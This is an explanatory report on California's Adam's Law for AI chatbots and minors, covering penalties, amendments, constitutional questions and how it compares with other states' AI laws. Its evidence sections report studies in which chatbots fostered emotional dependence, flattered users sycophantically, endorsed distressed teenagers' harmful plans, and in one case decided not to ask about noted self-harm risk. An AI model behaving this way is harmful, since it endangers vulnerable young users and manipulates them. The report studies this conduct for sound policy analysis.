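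Companies must let third parties tell them about risks to children, and the attorney general must set up a public complaints system by January 1, 2028. By that date, companies must also have tested their safety features on children and parents to make sure people can find and use them, and they must repeat the tests every two years.

### Fines and lawsuits

The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue a company that breaks the law, and they do not have to prove that any child was harmed. For each affected child, the maximum civil penalty is $5,000 per negligent violation and $15,000 per intentional one.

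A negligent fault that affects 10,000 children can therefore cost a company up to $50 million (10,000 × $5,000). If the company deliberately removed the two-hour daily limit for that many children, the maximum would be $150 million.

The Illinois Act deals with catastrophes, yet its maximum penalty is only $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum for a negligent violation of Adam's Law is $50 million. A negligent violation affecting 201 children could bring a penalty above Illinois's maximum for a first violation.

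The difference arises because Illinois counts only violations, while California multiplies each violation by the number of children affected. These figures are maximums, and a judge would be unlikely to impose $50 million for a fault the company fixed within a day. Even so, a chatbot company with millions of young users faces much larger potential penalties under Adam's Law than a frontier developer does under the Illinois Act. Local prosecutors also have an incentive to sue, because their offices keep the penalties they win.

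Families can sue too, but only if the child suffered actual harm. The harm must also result from a violation of one of five groups of duties:

- the crisis protocol
- the general safeguards, such as usage reminders
- the default settings and parental controls
- the notices that the chatbot is AI
- the measures against forbidden behaviour

Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. A family that wins can recover its actual losses and legal fees, and ask for a court order that the company change its conduct.

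Lucia's parents could therefore sue if the chatbot urged her to starve herself, the company had taken no reasonable measures to prevent it, and she became ill. Only public prosecutors could act under this law if the company sold her data, misjudged her age or skipped its audit.

A family can still sue for wrongful death or a defective product, as the Raines did. It can also sue under what remains of SB 243, which has a $1,000 minimum payment. But Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for minors, so for those protections a family must now rely on Adam's Law, which has no guaranteed minimum.

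### What legislators softened over the summer

The Assembly amended the bill on August 17 and again on August 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The version of June 25, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, was tougher on companies in most respects:

| | June 25 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to a linked parent | Within 12 hours, if the account shows a substantial risk of any covered harm | As soon as practicable, for a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm; the company may offer a crisis line instead |
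| Risk assessment | Every year, using data from actual use and considering different age groups | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Memory | Company deletes conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agrees to memory | Memory off by default, with no general duty to delete; looser rules from age 16 |
| Advertising | No product advertisements in chats | Labelled advertisements based on the current session |
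| Audits | Every year, with full reports to the attorney general | Every two years, with summaries to the attorney general; smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| Public information about audits | Yearly report by the attorney general; data for researchers | High-level summary on the company's website |
| Tests of safety features with users | Every year | Every two years |
| Reports from the public to the company | Open to other members of the public | No right to see other people's reports |
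| Suits by families | For actual harm from any violation, with punitive damages | For actual harm from five groups of duties, with minimum levels of financial and emotional harm and no mention of punitive damages |

Prosecutors also lost an explicit right to seek punitive damages, but the fines per child stayed the same.

The change to parental alerts matters most for a child in Lucia's position. Under the June version, her mother would have received an alert about a substantial risk of any of several kinds of serious harm, including severe emotional harm. Under the final law, the company does not have to alert her unless Lucia dies or seriously harms herself. The changes to the audits matter more for everyone else, because researchers will have much less information to judge whether the law works.

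Some changes made the law stricter for companies. The June version turned off notifications only at certain hours (midnight to 6 a.m. and school hours, according to TechNet), while the final law turns them off all day. Legislators also added explicit rules against simulated romance, claims of a special relationship and encouraging emotional reliance. They replaced a convoluted definition of "excessively sycophantic" replies with the simpler rule on praise and flattery, which applies whether or not the flattery keeps the child chatting. Companies must now prevent more kinds of behaviour but have fewer people checking on them, so the law's effect will depend largely on how actively prosecutors enforce it.

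### The gap between January and July 2027

The law takes effect in stages:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Companies must determine ages or treat everyone as a child; SB 243's rules for minors end |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, default limits, crisis protocol, forbidden behaviours, and advertising and data rules begin |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general's complaints system and the first tests of safety features |
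| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of chatbots already on the market |
| January 1, 2032 | Audit exemption for smaller companies ends |

The first two dates leave a six-month gap between the old rules and their replacements. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for users the operator knows are minors. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them, as GovBuddy notes, and Adam's Law sets no later date for the deletion. The sections that replace the old rules start on July 1.

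If Lucia had signed up in February 2027, the company would have had to find out that she was 15. But SB 243's specific duties towards minors, such as the break reminders and the measures against sexually explicit images, would no longer have applied. A company that chose to treat everyone as a child would have been in much the same position, because the protections it would have had to give everyone would not yet have been in force.

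SB 243's rules for users of all ages, including the suicide protocol, would still protect her. Criminal law on child sexual abuse material would still apply, and ordinary negligence suits would still be possible.

The gap is probably an accident. TechNet had complained that companies would have to follow two overlapping sets of rules for minors, so legislators deleted the older set, apparently without noticing that the newer one started later. SB 300, another bill that would have amended the same section, went to the inactive file on August 30, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026), so it did not close the gap. The legislature could still close it with an urgency bill early in 2027.

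Large companies seem unlikely to remove their protections for teenagers for six months and then restore them, but a small app that added break reminders only because SB 243 required them could legally turn them off on January 1.

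## Will the chatbot rules protect children, and are they constitutional?

Most of Adam's Law starts in July 2027, so nobody can yet measure its effect on children. Tests on simulated teenagers suggest that simple instructions to a chatbot can sharply reduce romantic talk and emotional dependence, but getting it to notice an indirect sign of suicide risk is much harder. There is little evidence that break reminders or time limits help. Courts seem most likely to uphold the notices that a chatbot is a machine, and least likely to uphold the limits on flattery and emotional talk.

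### How many children use chatbots for company?

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 for its 2026 census of young people's media use. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The share rose from 36% of 9-year-olds to 73% of 13-year-olds. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that most children say they use chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. That supports California's decision to cover general assistants as well as companion apps.

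In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The figures for American teenagers may well be lower, because the survey included adults and because young people in the United States, Canada and Britain showed the least interest in AI.

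Young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Chatbots may take up time they would otherwise spend with friends, lonely children may turn to chatbots, or something else, such as trouble at home, may lead to both. Gallup's researchers said their findings could not distinguish between these explanations.

An experiment can give better evidence, because the researchers decide who uses AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI.

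But 84.4% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, not for company. Some said they had asked other people for help when they were without it. If that explains the result, a chatbot could reduce a teenager's contact with other people just by helping with chemistry, and a ban on simulated romance would not prevent that.

### How do chatbots answer a child in distress?

In 2025 tests, companion apps responded much worse than general assistants to simulated teenagers who needed help. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 25 popular chatbots on three cases: a teenager with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one who was using drugs. Two paediatricians graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged the responses appropriate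 in 25 of the general assistants' 30 conversations (83.3%), but in only 10 of the companions' 45 (22.2%). The assistants referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 22 of their 30 conversations, and the companions in 5 of their 45.

A smaller study by Clark (2025), *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, had similar results. Clark put six harmful proposals from fictional teenagers to ten therapy and companion bots. The two companion bots endorsed the proposals 58% of the time, and the eight therapy bots did so 25% of the time. When a depressed girl said she planned to join her AI friends "in eternity", three of the ten bots supported the plan.

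These results make the law's audit exemption for smaller companies look worse, because it probably applies to specialised companion apps, which most need an audit.

The largest recent test is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios involving teenagers aged 13 to 17, and the researchers turned them into 983 versions in which the teenager reveals more or less, accepts or declines help, or argues with a refusal. One AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and another graded the replies against 22 criteria. In about half the conversations, the researchers also told the chatbot that the user was aged 13 to 17 and instructed it to put safety first, avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, and encourage the teenager to seek support from people they trust.

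| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging or failing to address emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Failing to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The researchers counted a chatbot as failing a scenario if it failed any version of it, so a child would encounter fewer failures in a single conversation than these figures suggest. The comparison between the columns is more useful. A company that knows a user is 15 can apparently get much of the way towards meeting the law's rules on romance and emotional reliance with a short set of instructions, although many of the improved replies were still only partly adequate.

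Other rules will take more work. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from diagnosing a child, but even with the extra instruction, the chatbots failed on mental-health diagnosis in 60% of the scenarios where it came up. When the teenager pushed back against a refusal, chatbots without the instruction failed about 12 percentage points more often on diagnosing mental illness and helping with substance misuse. In one conversation, Grok 4.7's saved reasoning included the conclusion that a teenager was still thinking about self-harm, followed by a decision not to ask about it.

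No real teenager took part in these conversations or checked that the simulated teenagers were realistic. In a trial, the AI grader agreed with most of the clinicians on 91% of judgments, but most of those judgments were about whether a criterion applied. It agreed less closely with them on how good a reply was. The researchers tested the models through their programming interfaces, which may leave out filters that companies add to their apps.

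When a chatbot does detect that a child is in danger, Adam's Law may require it only to connect the child to a crisis line. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that offering a number is only the bare minimum. They work for Crisis Text Line, so they have no obvious reason to play down such services. They cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, despite the chatbot's referrals, and some found the referral itself distressing.

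The law's direct connection to a crisis line is easier for a child to use than a phone number, so it may work better. But Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend, and no study that followed young users over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide or willingness to seek help.

### Does flattery do harm?

The best evidence on flattery comes from Cheng and colleagues at Stanford. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), they found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If people approved of an action 40 times in 100, chatbots would approve of it about 60 times. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the paper in support of the bill.

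They also ran experiments in which participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree with and validate the user, and half got one that was not sycophantic. After a single conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot were less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship, and more convinced that they were right. People also trusted sycophantic chatbots more and were keener to use them again, so a company that wants frequent users has little reason to reduce sycophancy.

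Ben Tappin objects in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the answer depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. A teenager who doesn't ask a chatbot about a quarrel may ask her best friend, who could take her side just as readily. The human replies in the Stanford comparison were crowdsourced, so they don't show how a friend would have answered.

The study also matches the final law less closely than it matched the June draft. The draft addressed replies that validate a user's preferences or desires in order to keep the user engaged, which is close to what the Stanford researchers measured. The final text covers excessive "praise or flattery". A chatbot could probably comply with that rule while telling a boy, without praising him, that he was right to stop speaking to his sister.

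### Do reminders, time limits and parental controls work?

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may do little for the children who are most attached to one. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders could increase isolated people's distress, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They told The Independent that some users confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or tell the whole school. Reminding those users that it is a machine may therefore not discourage them.

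Their paper does not report an experiment, and they accept that carefully worded and timed reminders can be useful in some contexts. Their argument is also weaker against reminders to take a break, which are meant to interrupt a long session rather than correct a false belief.

The time limits will make no difference to most children. In the Common Sense Media survey, those who had used AI the day before spent about an hour with it, well below the law's two-hour daily limit. The limit matters for heavy users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, includes an account from a user who was "giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". A limit could give such a user some of that time back, unless they moved to another company's chatbot. Zhao and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think that less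 use could help, but its participants gave up AI completely, and nobody knows whether cutting use from four hours to two has a similar effect.

In the same study of overreliance, one user kept reminding a character of their shared past because it kept forgetting. The rule that turns memory off by default may therefore make an attachment more tiring without ending it.

Parents can relax or tighten the limits, but few may link an account. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told a Senate hearing that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Adam's Law requires companies to promote their parental controls, which may raise the figure for chatbots. If it stays near 2%, the default settings will matter far more than the controls, and very few parents will receive alerts.

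### How well can a company tell who is a child?

To establish a user's age, which lawmakers call age assurance, companies can ask for a date of birth, accept an age signal from the device, estimate age from a face or behaviour, or check an identity document. The number of 9-year-olds on chatbots with a minimum age of 13 suggests that simply asking users their age doesn't work well. Only nine of the 25 chatbots that Brewster and colleagues tested had any age check, even though the researchers counted typing in a date of birth as a check.

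Age estimates can miss minors or wrongly flag adults as minors. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors, and its test catches 90% of minors but wrongly flags 5% of adults. The test flags 90 minors and misses ten. It also flags 45 of the 900 adults, so a third of the 135 people flagged are adults. That share is high even though the test is right about 95% of adults, because the app has nine times as many adults as minors.

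The same test would do better on an app popular with teenagers. If 500 of the 1,000 users were minors, it would flag 450 minors and 25 adults, so only about 5% of the people flagged would be adults. A company can make its test stricter to catch more minors, but it will then flag more adults too.

Software that estimates age from a person's face gives only rough results near the age of 18. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested six of these programs in 2024 and found an average error of about three years on one large set of photographs. An app that relies on such a program has to treat many 20-year-olds as children or many 16-year-olds as adults.

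California relies mainly on a device signal, which makes different mistakes because it only passes on what someone entered when setting up the phone. It will rarely label an adult as a child, since somebody would have to enter the wrong date. It will more often label a child as an adult, when the child uses a parent's device or sets one up alone. Nobody yet knows how common that will be, because the system has not started.

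The signal also makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know a user's age. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that, under the Digital Age Assurance Act, an app developer that receives a signal counts as knowing the user's age range wherever that person uses the app, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. If Lucia's phone has identified her as between 13 and 15, the company can't treat her as an adult when she logs in on a laptop.

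### What do the rules cost in privacy?

The 45 adults the test wrongly flagged would have to accept a child's settings or prove their age, perhaps by uploading a driving licence. People who use a chatbot to discuss an illness or a divorce may not want the company to have their legal name. The documents can also leak. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which many had submitted to appeal against a decision about their age.

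This objection applies much more to California's fallback tests than to its device signal, which doesn't reveal who the user is.

The crisis rules also raise privacy concerns. To find a suicidal child, a company has to examine what all its young users write, and it must sometimes keep the most sensitive conversations for three years. Mock and colleagues note that teenagers often fear their parents will find out if they tell a professional about self-harm. Safety alerts could lead some to hide their distress from chatbots for the same reason, which would make it harder to detect.

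Supporters can reply that the software already processes every message to answer it, and that what companies would do without the law is a greater threat to children. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told legislators that children disclose intimate details to chatbots and that many developers plan to use such data for advertising. Adam's Law restricts that use and bans the sale of the data. On balance, it probably improves most children's privacy, while adults who have to go through a fallback check lose some of theirs.

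### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment limits how states can regulate speech, so whether the chatbot rules are constitutional depends largely on whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. If they don't, almost any reasonable safety rule will survive a First Amendment challenge. If they do, courts apply one of two tests. A law that restricts speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny, under which the state must have a compelling reason and use the narrowest means. The state usually loses under this test. A law that applies regardless of content faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must have an important reason and not restrict much more speech than necessary.

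The Assembly committee's staff argued that chatbots are largely outside the First Amendment. A conventional program delivers a message that a person chose in advance, whereas a language model composes its reply one fragment at a time, and its developers can't predict what it will write. The staff relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. She suggested that the link to a person's right to speak may weaken as a system makes more decisions by itself. The staff also quoted Cass Sunstein of Harvard, who sees no more reason to give free-speech rights to an AI system than to a toaster.

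But Sunstein himself says that restrictions on AI speech might violate the rights of human beings. The staff also quoted Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who wrote that AI programs have no self to express. But the same article concludes that the programs' output should generally be protected, mainly because users have a right to read it and to use it in their own speech. For example, a girl who asks a chatbot about contraception is seeking information, even if no person writes the answer.

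Developers can also claim rights of their own, since they put great effort into deciding how a chatbot should talk and which views it should avoid. Adam's Law may strengthen that claim, because the more closely a company controls what its chatbot says to children, the more the output looks like the company's own speech.

The Character.AI case left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. When the judge let the case proceed, she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that it was. She also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and the case settled without an appeal court reviewing it.

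### How have similar laws fared?

Children have free-speech rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state cited studies linking the games to aggression, but the Court said a correlation did not prove that the games caused aggression. A state that defended its chatbot law with Gallup's loneliness figures would have the same problem. The Stanford experiments are better evidence because the researchers controlled which chatbot people used, though they measured attitudes after a short conversation, not lasting harm to children.

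The Supreme Court was more sympathetic to Texas in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). It voted six to three to uphold a law that requires a website to check visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny because it reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, and that the burden on adults who must prove their age is incidental.

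Under *Paxton*, a state can require age checks, including identity documents, for material that children have no right to see. The ruling leaves open whether a state can require them for material that children may lawfully read, which is most of what a general assistant produces.

Lower courts have been dealing with that problem in cases about social media and app stores, many of them brought by NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies:

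- In September 2025 the federal appeals court for California refused to block most of the state's law on addictive feeds. It did block a rule that hid "like" counts from children by default. It found the challenge to the law's age checks premature, because they start only in 2027. A trial judge had earlier blocked the law's limits on notifications at night and during school hours.
- In 2026 the same court rejected the argument that California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law on websites that children are likely to use, was invalid as a whole because it restricted speech by content. Injunctions still block parts of that law on free-speech and vagueness grounds, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.
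- In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent for social media while a challenge continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that order but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.
- In December 2025 a federal trial judge in Texas blocked a law requiring app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for a minor's downloads. He compared it to making bookshops check every customer at the door. Texas appealed.

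Challengers in California have had more success against particular clauses than in getting whole laws struck down, so a court would probably judge the rules in Adam's Law one by one.

### Which chatbot rules would survive?

The notices are the easiest to defend. The Supreme Court generally lets states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, and a notice that a chatbot is an AI system fits that description. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the advertising limits would also survive a court challenge. It reasoned that an advertisement inside a friendly conversation can feel like a recommendation from a friend, which gives the state a strong reason to protect children from it. The committee's constitutional analysis covered the notices and the advertising limits, but not the time limits or most of the rules on what a chatbot may say.

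**Content rules.** The Assembly committee's staff argued that the bill mostly targets statements that would expose an adult to criminal or civil liability if made to a child. That is a good defence of the rules on sexual material and encouraging suicide, but not of the others, because an adult may lawfully flatter a 15-year-old or tell her that she can always rely on him. If a chatbot's output is speech, these rules restrict it because of its content, and the state would have to justify them under strict scrutiny.

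The start-ups' complaint about vagueness could also be made against the ban on excessive praise. The Senate Judiciary Committee contrasted clear prohibitions with the Design Code's vague tests of what might harm a child, and a ban on flattery is much closer to those tests. The ban on claiming to be conscious also differs from the plain notice that a chatbot is a machine, because philosophers still disagree about what consciousness requires. California's best answer is that these rules govern a product's design, like a limit on how loud a toy can be, but courts would have to accept that the chatbot's replies are not speech.

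**Time limits.** A two-hour limit applies whatever a child is discussing, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. California could argue that the limit leaves children free to read and talk anywhere else, and that any parent can lift it. But the Court in *Brown* was not persuaded by a similar argument, and described such laws as imposing "governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto". A court might also ask why a 17-year-old needs the same limit as a 10-year-old. The limits seem more likely to survive than the flattery rule, but the state has little direct evidence that they help.

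**Age checks.** California has a stronger case for its age checks than Texas had for its app-store law. California's device signal doesn't require anyone to prove their age or get permission for each download, and a user the company judges to be a child normally gets a restricted chatbot rather than none. The fallback checks are more vulnerable to a legal challenge because they can require adults to identify themselves before discussing lawful subjects. Adam's Law borrows those checks from the law on addictive feeds, so a new challenge to that law's age rules in 2027 could decide whether the checks survive in both laws.

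## How different are the states' AI laws, and what does the difference cost?

The technology industry's main argument for a single federal law is that following different AI rules in different states is expensive. The rules do differ, but far fewer of them bind private companies than the usual counts suggest, and a company can nearly always comply with all of them by following the strictest. The argument is strongest for small chatbot companies and weakest for the laboratories that train frontier models. The best-known estimates don't measure the cost of the differences themselves.

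### How many state AI laws are there?

In March 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that fifty states were going in fifty different directions and cited 1,200 AI bills introduced that year. The National Conference of State Legislatures later counted 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted in 2026, according to *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026).

Most state AI bills fail, and most that pass place no specific duties on AI companies. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 144 were enacted. Of those 144 laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Another 22 applied only to government bodies, such as a California law that requires police to disclose when they used AI to write a report. Another 27 contained no mandates and did things like set up a study group. Only 28, about a fifth,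 put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI.

A chatbot company can ignore most of the other 116. Deepfake laws mainly punish the people who make or spread the images, though a few also apply to websites. Texas, for example, requires websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

Other researchers have used different definitions, but all of these counts put the number of laws that bind private companies in the dozens, not the hundreds. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, found that 33 of the 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulated developers or deployers, and that those 33 came from only 12 states. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) counted 27 laws in 14 states over the same three years, fewer than MultiState found in 2025 alone. MultiState used a broad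 definition. An earlier version of its list, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), includes a law that requires food-delivery apps to let customers reach a person.

The totals for 2026 are harder to interpret. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. The legislatures' figure of 280 covers more of the year and probably also uses a broader definition. If a fifth of those laws bind private companies, as in MultiState's count for 2025, the year added about 56 such laws. The share may be higher, because legislators turned towards chatbots and consumer protection in 2026.

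### What do the binding laws regulate?

The frontier-model laws are the smallest group. Only California, New York and Illinois have full versions, and Connecticut has copied just the whistleblower protections.

A second group of laws restricts chatbots that offer therapy. Illinois's law, passed in 2025, is one of the strictest. It allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, including therapy by AI over the internet. Therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions, or make treatment decisions on its own. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they aren't human, label advertisements and keep users' health information from third parties. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts at least eight states with such laws: Illinois, Utah, Nevada, Delaware, Maine,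 Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont.

Laws on automated decisions affect many more businesses, because they apply to companies that merely use AI. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI to discriminate against job applicants, whether directly or through a stand-in for race such as a zip code. That rule has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. Connecticut lets consumers opt out of profiling that feeds automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which would include a refused loan. Colorado had a much broader law against discrimination by AI, but legislators scaled it back in 2026. At least six new laws in 2026 restricted how health insurers use AI, in Republican states like Iowa as well as Democratic ones like Washington.

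States are also requiring more of employers. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), a law firm's review, describes a first wave of laws that mostly made employers tell applicants about automated tools and a second wave that requires audits, reports and steps against discrimination. A national retailer may therefore face more varied AI rules in hiring than a frontier developer faces in any part of its business.

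Finally, a few states have general AI statutes, but these are narrower than they sound. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits using AI to encourage self-harm or crime, to infringe constitutional rights, or to discriminate unlawfully. The ban on discrimination requires proof of intent, so a tool does not violate it merely by rejecting more applicants of one race. Legislators also removed many of the bill's duties on private companies before passing it. Utah's general statute requires some licensed professionals, such as mental-health providers, to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, while telemarketers must do so only if asked.

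### How do the companion-chatbot laws compare?

Companion chatbots were the most active area of state AI legislation in 2026. Brennen counted eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control that passed companion-chatbot or similar laws in the first half of the year. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, compared the laws of twelve states. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

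All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help, but they otherwise vary. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares the clauses of California's first chatbot law with those of Oregon's and Washington's 2026 laws. New York's law is older and shorter, and only the attorney general can enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). The table uses California's newer rules for children, from Adam's Law, where they replace the old ones.

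| | New York | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026; most new rules for children from July 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Which chatbots | Designed to simulate a relationship | Able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Designed to simulate a relationship, in three listed ways | Able to sustain a relationship |
| When the rules for minors apply | No separate rules | A device signal or other age test shows the user is under 18 | The company knows, or has reason to believe, that the user is a minor | The company knows the user is a minor, or directs the chatbot at minors |
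| Reminders that it is AI | Every three hours | Periodically, for minors in long conversations | Every three hours for minors, with advice to take a break | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors |
| Crisis duty | Detect and refer | Refer; if a child is in imminent danger, alert a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line | Refer, then do more if the user remains at risk | Detect and refer, including for eating disorders |
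| Who can sue | Attorney general | Injured users; prosecutors too, over the rules for children | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation | Injured users, under the state's consumer protection law |

The definitions matter most, because they determine whether a company has any duties at all. Oregon's law covers a chatbot only if it remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. An assistant that remembers its users but discusses their feelings only when they raise the subject would fall outside Oregon's law and probably inside Washington's. The definitions in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader still, covering any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. Hawaii has no such exceptions. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that even a chatbot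 a company uses to build brand loyalty could become a regulated companion under Washington's definition.

The reminders are easier to compare. If a 15-year-old in Seattle chats for two and a half hours, the chatbot must show her a notice at the start and again after the first and second hours. In the same chat in Portland, Oregon, the chatbot would have to disclose that it is AI, but she would stop before the first required reminder to take a break.

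States also differ in how much a company must do to identify children. Oregon's phrase "reason to believe" probably means that a company can't ignore a user who keeps mentioning middle school. Colorado goes further and requires companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age. Georgia has a similar requirement, but limits it according to the risk that a child could reach sexually explicit features.

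Unlike the other states, Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. California's AB 1064 contained nearly the same test, but Governor Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would shut children out of using chatbots. If he was right, some companies may exclude minors in Connecticut while serving them everywhere else.

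How much a company might have to pay for a mistake depends partly on whether users can sue and what they can recover. Oregon and California's SB 243 both set minimum damages of $1,000 per violation. A court in Washington can triple a user's actual damages, up to $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. New York's chatbot law gives users no right to sue.

Some of the remaining uncertainty may shrink without new legislation. Colorado's law, like many of the others, requires companies to take "reasonable measures" but doesn't define what is reasonable. In August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed rules listing what his office would consider, such as whether effective safeguards were available and how well the company tested, monitored and fixed its product. Tobey and colleagues expect courts and regulators elsewhere to look to the final version when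 interpreting similar wording.

### Do any of the laws contradict one another?

Two laws strictly conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. Gluck's comparison of the three western states shows many differences but no such conflict. For example, a company can satisfy both Washington's rule and Oregon's by giving every minor an hourly reminder with a suggestion to take a break. It can also vary its settings by location, because each law protects users in its own state.

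Following the strictest rule everywhere has drawbacks, though. Gluck expects some operators to show hourly notices to all users because that is simpler than working out who is a minor in Washington. People in the other 49 states would then get reminders their own legislators didn't require, and it isn't clear that such reminders help.

The Illinois and Utah therapy laws come closer to a conflict. A chatbot that talks to patients as a therapist can be legal in Utah if it makes the required disclosures, but it would be illegal in Illinois whatever precautions the company took. The company can obey both laws by blocking users in Illinois, so the laws do not contradict each other, but it would lose that market rather than just have to add a few notices. Connecticut's rule on foreseeable harm could have the same effect on chatbots for teenagers.

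Oregon's crisis duty comes closest to truly contradicting other states' laws. If a user remains suicidal after receiving a crisis number, the company must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice, but the law doesn't define the term. A company might have its chatbot coach the user through the crisis. In Illinois, a prosecutor could call that unlicensed therapy, and in California it might look like an attempt to treat a child's mental health. But the company could meet Oregon's duty by passing the user to a trained person, which would cause much less difficulty in the other two states. The main problem is the duty's vagueness, which would trouble even a company that operated only in Oregon.

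California and Oregon also have different laws on age checks, but a company can comply with both. California relies mainly on the device's age signal, while Oregon also counts other clues. If a phone identifies its owner as an adult but the owner writes like a 13-year-old, the company can switch to the settings for minors in both states, because California does not forbid giving those settings to an adult.

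### What does compliance cost?

The most careful estimate of what state rules on automated decisions cost comes from California. In 2024 the state was drafting rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions under its consumer privacy law. It commissioned an official impact assessment from economists at Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University, according to the article *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets.

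The economists put the first-year cost at about $3.4 billion. A copy of the article on the forum LessWrong, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, breaks the figure down:

| Part of the rules | First-year cost | Yearly cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125–250 million |
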